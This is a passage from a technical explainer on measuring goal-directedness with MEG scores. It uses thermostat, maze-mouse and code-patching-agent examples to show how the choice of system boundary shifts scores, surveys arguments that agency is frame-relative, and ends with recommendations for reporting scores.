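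The most informative test, and usually the one that takes the most work, is to intervene on the part that the analyst moved and see whether behaviour changes. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two noughts-and-crosses players, one that works out its best move by searching ahead and one that looks up each move in a table. They play identically, so they get the same MEG score. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, but the player using the table loses to almost anyone. The experimenter has to compare success rates here, because MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it and can give a high score to a player that reliably loses.

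An analyst who uses interventions still has to choose a boundary. Kenton and colleagues point out that most trained reinforcement-learning policies, like the table, do not adapt when their actions start to have different effects, because training has fixed their weights. Retraining would produce a different policy. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst tests the training process, which passes, or the finished policy, which usually fails.

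MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the procedure for discovering agents requires the analyst to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning variables that determine how others behave, but gives no rule for choosing them. The mouse example can have the same causal structure with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version.

### The tests applied

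The table gives the result that does most to settle each case.

| Shift | Score before and after | Most telling result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten temperature levels instead of two | 0.120 → 1.158 | Counting five levels as comfortable restores 0.120 | Artifact |
| Cellar absorbed into the system | 0 → 0.693 | With a random switch, the cellar is still always comfortable | Artifact |
| Three memory bits set one by one instead of all at once | Ceiling 2.773 → 6.438 | The agent can take the same route with the same success | Artifact |
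| Patch scored by token instead of by choice of patch | 0.054 → 10.38 | A random choice among the four patches still scores 6.35 | Mostly artifact |
| Agent writes in the notebook itself | 0.693 → 1.386 | Both scores are 100% of their ceilings | Disputed |
| Open gate relabelled as a decision | 0.19 → 0.67 | Depends on whether the gate would adapt | Undecided |
| Sensor absorbed | 0.693 → 0.368 | A better sensor raises only the second score | Different question |
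| Calculator absorbed | 0.951 → 1.610 | A calculator that is right 30% of the time lowers only the second score | Different question |
| Scaffold absorbed | 0.094 → 0.627 | A random guesser scores 0 before and 0.242 after | Different question |
| Path removed from the floor | Average reward 6,467 → 184 | Newly trained learners earn far less | Change in the system |
| Tests and retries removed | 0.627 → 0.054 | Success falls from 78.4% to 40% | Change in the system |
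| Calculator's accuracy cut from 95% to 30% | 1.610 → 0.128 | Correct answers fall from 86.5% to 28% | Change in the system |

The shift caused by the finer temperature scale is the clearest artifact, because the finer scale doesn't change how often the room becomes comfortable. On either scale, the success rate is 74% normally and 20% if the sensor gives the wrong reading every time.

The verdict on the cellar is less certain because it depends on the question. If the question is how well the walls insulate, the shift is real, since a hole in the wall would lower the outer score and leave the inner one at zero. The outer score of 0.693 is then a reasonable, if roundabout, way to express a 100% success rate. If the question is whether the thermostat, or anything else in the cellar, is pursuing comfort, the shift is an artifact. The chance rate of 0.5 describes a cellar whose temperature varies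 at random, which no tampering with the sensor or switch can produce. In the heated room, the same chance rate is real because randomising the switch lowers success to 50%.

The shift from changing the memory interface is a borderline artifact, because the two interfaces are different programs and switching between them is a physical change. But the change need not affect the route, the loads delivered or the reward. The ceiling rises only because a procedure that used to take one step now takes four.

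For tokens, the rise in the score is mostly an artifact, because renaming a variable can add 9.2 nats without fixing any more bugs. Part of the rise can still be informative. Some agents fail to write valid commands, and a choice among four finished patches doesn't test whether they can produce a patch at all. Even for those agents, the size of the rise depends mostly on the length of the text.

The shift from absorbing the scaffold into the agent is real, even though the system succeeds 78.4% of the time under both descriptions, because the score's baseline changes. With the scaffold outside, the score compares the model with a random guesser that has the same tests and retries, which is the comparison an engineer needs when choosing between language models. With the scaffold inside, it compares the whole system with one that submits a patch at random, which is what a customer needs when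 choosing between finished products.

The score alone can't show whether the gate's shift is real or an artifact, because it is the same whatever holds the gate open. If the hinge has rusted, the increase is an artifact, as in the cellar example. If a keeper opens the gate to let the mouse through, the larger score measures the goal-directedness of the mouse and keeper as a team. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could rearrange the maze so that an open gate blocks the way to the cheese, and see whether anyone closes it.

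A real change in the system can also leave the score unchanged. When the tools are outside the agent's boundary, the agent still scores 0.951 after the calculator's accuracy drops to 30%.

### The disputed notebook

When the agent writes its own note and later reads it, the score is twice as high as when the memory is inside the agent, although the agent always succeeds in both cases.

The doubling is arguably an artifact, because the goal gives no reason to prefer one of the two codes to the other. The extra 0.693 nats come from fitting the code in hindsight, so they are not evidence about the goal.

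The case against is that the agent cannot succeed by writing at random. Its writing has to encode the cue, so pursuing the goal includes writing consistently. An observer can also learn the code in the first corridor and use it in all the later ones.

The two sides disagree about whether the goal hypothesis includes the code, and interventions can't settle this. Swapping the letters on the page makes the agent always turn the wrong way, which shows that it relies on its notes. But flipping a bit inside a neural network would have the same effect, so the result is no reason to score the two memories differently.

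The rank test favours the artifact side. Compare the careless agent, which writes perfectly and then turns at random, with an agent that writes correctly 70% of the time and follows its notes 70% of the time. The second agent succeeds in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of runs and the careless one in 50%. With the memory inside, they score 0.013 and 0, in the right order. With writing as a decision, the order reverses:

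1.4 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.471 − 0.306 = 0.165

The careless agent scores 0.262. A measure of how strongly behaviour indicates a goal should not rank an agent that does no better than chance above one that does better. The writing is a real regularity and may be worth studying, but the extra nats mix evidence about the goal with evidence about a convention.

### Arguments that every score is relative

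Abel and colleagues would regard all of these verdicts as relative to a prior choice. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs.
2. Nobody can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making some independent commitment.
3. The choice of commitment is arbitrary.
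4. Any measurement of agency is therefore relative to a reference frame, their name for the commitments taken together.

For boundaries, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world. For the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, and they cite Kenton and colleagues' admission that finding an agent depends on which variables are in the model. For goals, they point out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. For adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 claim that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

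The worked examples support step 2 for boundaries. The argument about goals is weaker against MEG. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits every behaviour, but it makes every policy equally good, so the most random policy chooses uniformly and the score is zero. Abel and colleagues mention a rock whose supposed goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. A rock has one option, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. It could score higher only if the analyst listed actions the rock cannot take, which is the mistake behind the cellar's 0.693.

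Step 3 is a separate claim, and the examples of multiple possible frames do not establish it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a rule. A choice made by such a rule would not be arbitrary.

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If, as Dennett holds, prediction justifies ascribing a goal, then there is no single correct ascription, because several different ones can each predict well in their own context. What counts as a goal or an agent also depends on how the analyst formalises the situation. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework, not an underlying property of the system.

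Some of their examples fail under MEG's definition. They argue from the grid without cheese that any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence, but MEG is zero in such cases. They point out that zero is the highest possible score there, but it is also the lowest, and as a share of the maximum it would be 0/0. The example of the cheese-craving stone, which cannot move, fails for the same reason as the rock, and they concede that the published theorem may already cover it. They are right that MEG is zero both for a mouse that would seek cheese and for one that wouldn't, but the two scores differ once there is cheese in the grid.

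Their granularity objection is harder to answer. They ask how anyone could distinguish wanting cheese from wanting one particular cheese. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions and only one leads to food, a piece of cheddar. A mouse that always goes there scores 1.386 for both cheese and cheddar, so the score can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Now suppose a second direction leads to brie.

| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for cheddar |
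|---|---|---|
| Chooses cheddar and brie equally often | 0.693 | 0.144 |
| Always chooses cheddar | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The first mouse's behaviour favours the broader goal, and the second mouse's favours the narrower one. So MEG can separate two goals if the environment offers a choice between them. But the cheddar goal could always be made more specific (this brand, or only today), and no finite set of experiments rules out every finer version. An analyst can therefore use the scores to compare the goals they have tested, but not to identify the one true description of what the mouse wants.

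Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that each decide where to go in response to the other. This creates a loop in the causal graph, which MEG does not allow. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, giving each time step its own variables removes the loop. If the mice reason about each other's strategies at the same time, the analyst needs game theory, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

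MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They write that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and may be misleadingly low if the variable a system is pursuing is not measured. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. A difference in only the first move may lead them to different parts of the environment, where their later behaviour gives very different amounts of evidence of goal-directedness.

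Their answer is to treat a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about goal-directedness. The score then depends on which variables are chosen, but given those variables and the actual probabilities, two analysts who calculate correctly get the same number. For unfamiliar conditions, they propose interventional tests, which they leave for future work. They also see promise in examining a system's internal workings, though they consider the methods immature.

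### Does dependence on a frame make the choice arbitrary?

A formal definition of agent and environment is not enough to pick a frame. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines both by the signals that pass between them, and notes that swapping actions with observations turns any agent into an environment and vice versa. MEG breaks this symmetry only once the analyst chooses a target. With comfort as the target, the controller scores 0.693. If the analyst instead makes the room the agent, with its final state as the decision and the switch as an input, the room scores 0.120.

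One response is that some systems draw their own boundaries. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a living organisation has to be identified by how it maintains, measures and controls itself before statistical models of its boundary mean anything. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the related worry that requiring an outside agent to separate a system from its surroundings leads to an infinite regress. This threatens theories on which a system is an agent only because another agent separates it from its surroundings. It doesn't threaten MEG, which requires only that an analyst choose some variables, because that choice doesn't make the mouse an agent. Self-maintenance is a plausible reason to draw a boundary around a mouse, but it can't help us place one around a thermostat or a scaffold, because neither maintains itself.

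In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a more widely applicable criterion for when a group can count as a single agent. To predict the effect of an intervention, one can either intervene in the detailed model and translate the result into coarse terms, or translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. The coarse model is valid only if both methods give the same probabilities. They prove that this holds for a simple actor-critic system described as one agent seeking reward, a description Kenton and colleagues had proposed without explaining what makes it legitimate.

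A description can also fail the criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents share a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and 0 otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick option 1 twice. Two separate agents, each responding to the other's choice, can get stuck on option 0 because neither gains by switching alone. Treating them as one agent then gives wrong predictions. If each instead expects the other to adapt to its choice, both pick option 1 and the single-agent description becomes valid.

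They also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as a single agent. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Payments reward truthful reports of preferences | 95.0% lower |
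| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The simulation is deliberately simple, and the result for the random citizen is poor partly because a suitable translation was hard to learn. Still, the same way of drawing boundaries works well under two voting rules and badly under the third, so its success depends on the countries, not just on the analyst's preferences.

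Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the parts of a supposed agent never change their behaviour in response to changes elsewhere, combining them cannot produce an agent that does. The conditions for this result include keeping the inputs distinct. MEG has no such guarantee, which is why absorbing the cellar into the agent can raise a score from zero to 0.693.

This criterion rules out some frames without selecting a unique one. For example, the actor-critic system can be validly described as two agents or as one. Recordings also rule out some frames, such as the memoryless description of the recall task, which implies that the cue and the turn are independent. The choice among the remaining frames depends on what the analyst wants to know, but each purpose can still have a correct answer. Jiang's analysis implies that the success rate of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary.

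### What a reported score should include

Because a score can move for so many reasons, it is comparable with another only if both come with the same six facts. For the language model with three tries at a patch, they are:

| | Scaffold outside | Scaffold inside |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Three proposals | One submitted patch |
| Options | Four patches per proposal | Four patches |
| Inputs | The code and earlier test results | The code |
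| Target | Whether the final patch is correct | Whether the final patch is correct |
| Success rate | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Chance rate | 57.8% | 25% |
| Score | 0.094 | 0.627 |

The rest of the table shows that both scores describe the same system, and that one is almost seven times the other because they use different comparisons. A reader who sees only the scores might mistake this for a difference between two systems.

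Both the success rate and the chance rate are necessary because a system that succeeds half as often as another can have the same score if its task has a lower chance rate. For real software tasks, where nobody has measured the chance rate, a report should give the score for a range of assumed chance rates.

In simple cases, a reader can recalculate the score from the two rates. If random events occur between steps, or a later decision lacks information that an earlier one had, the reader also needs the environment's probabilities. If noise follows the decision, as it does when an unreliable calculator is outside the boundary, the rates must measure how often the system picks the best option, not how often it succeeds.
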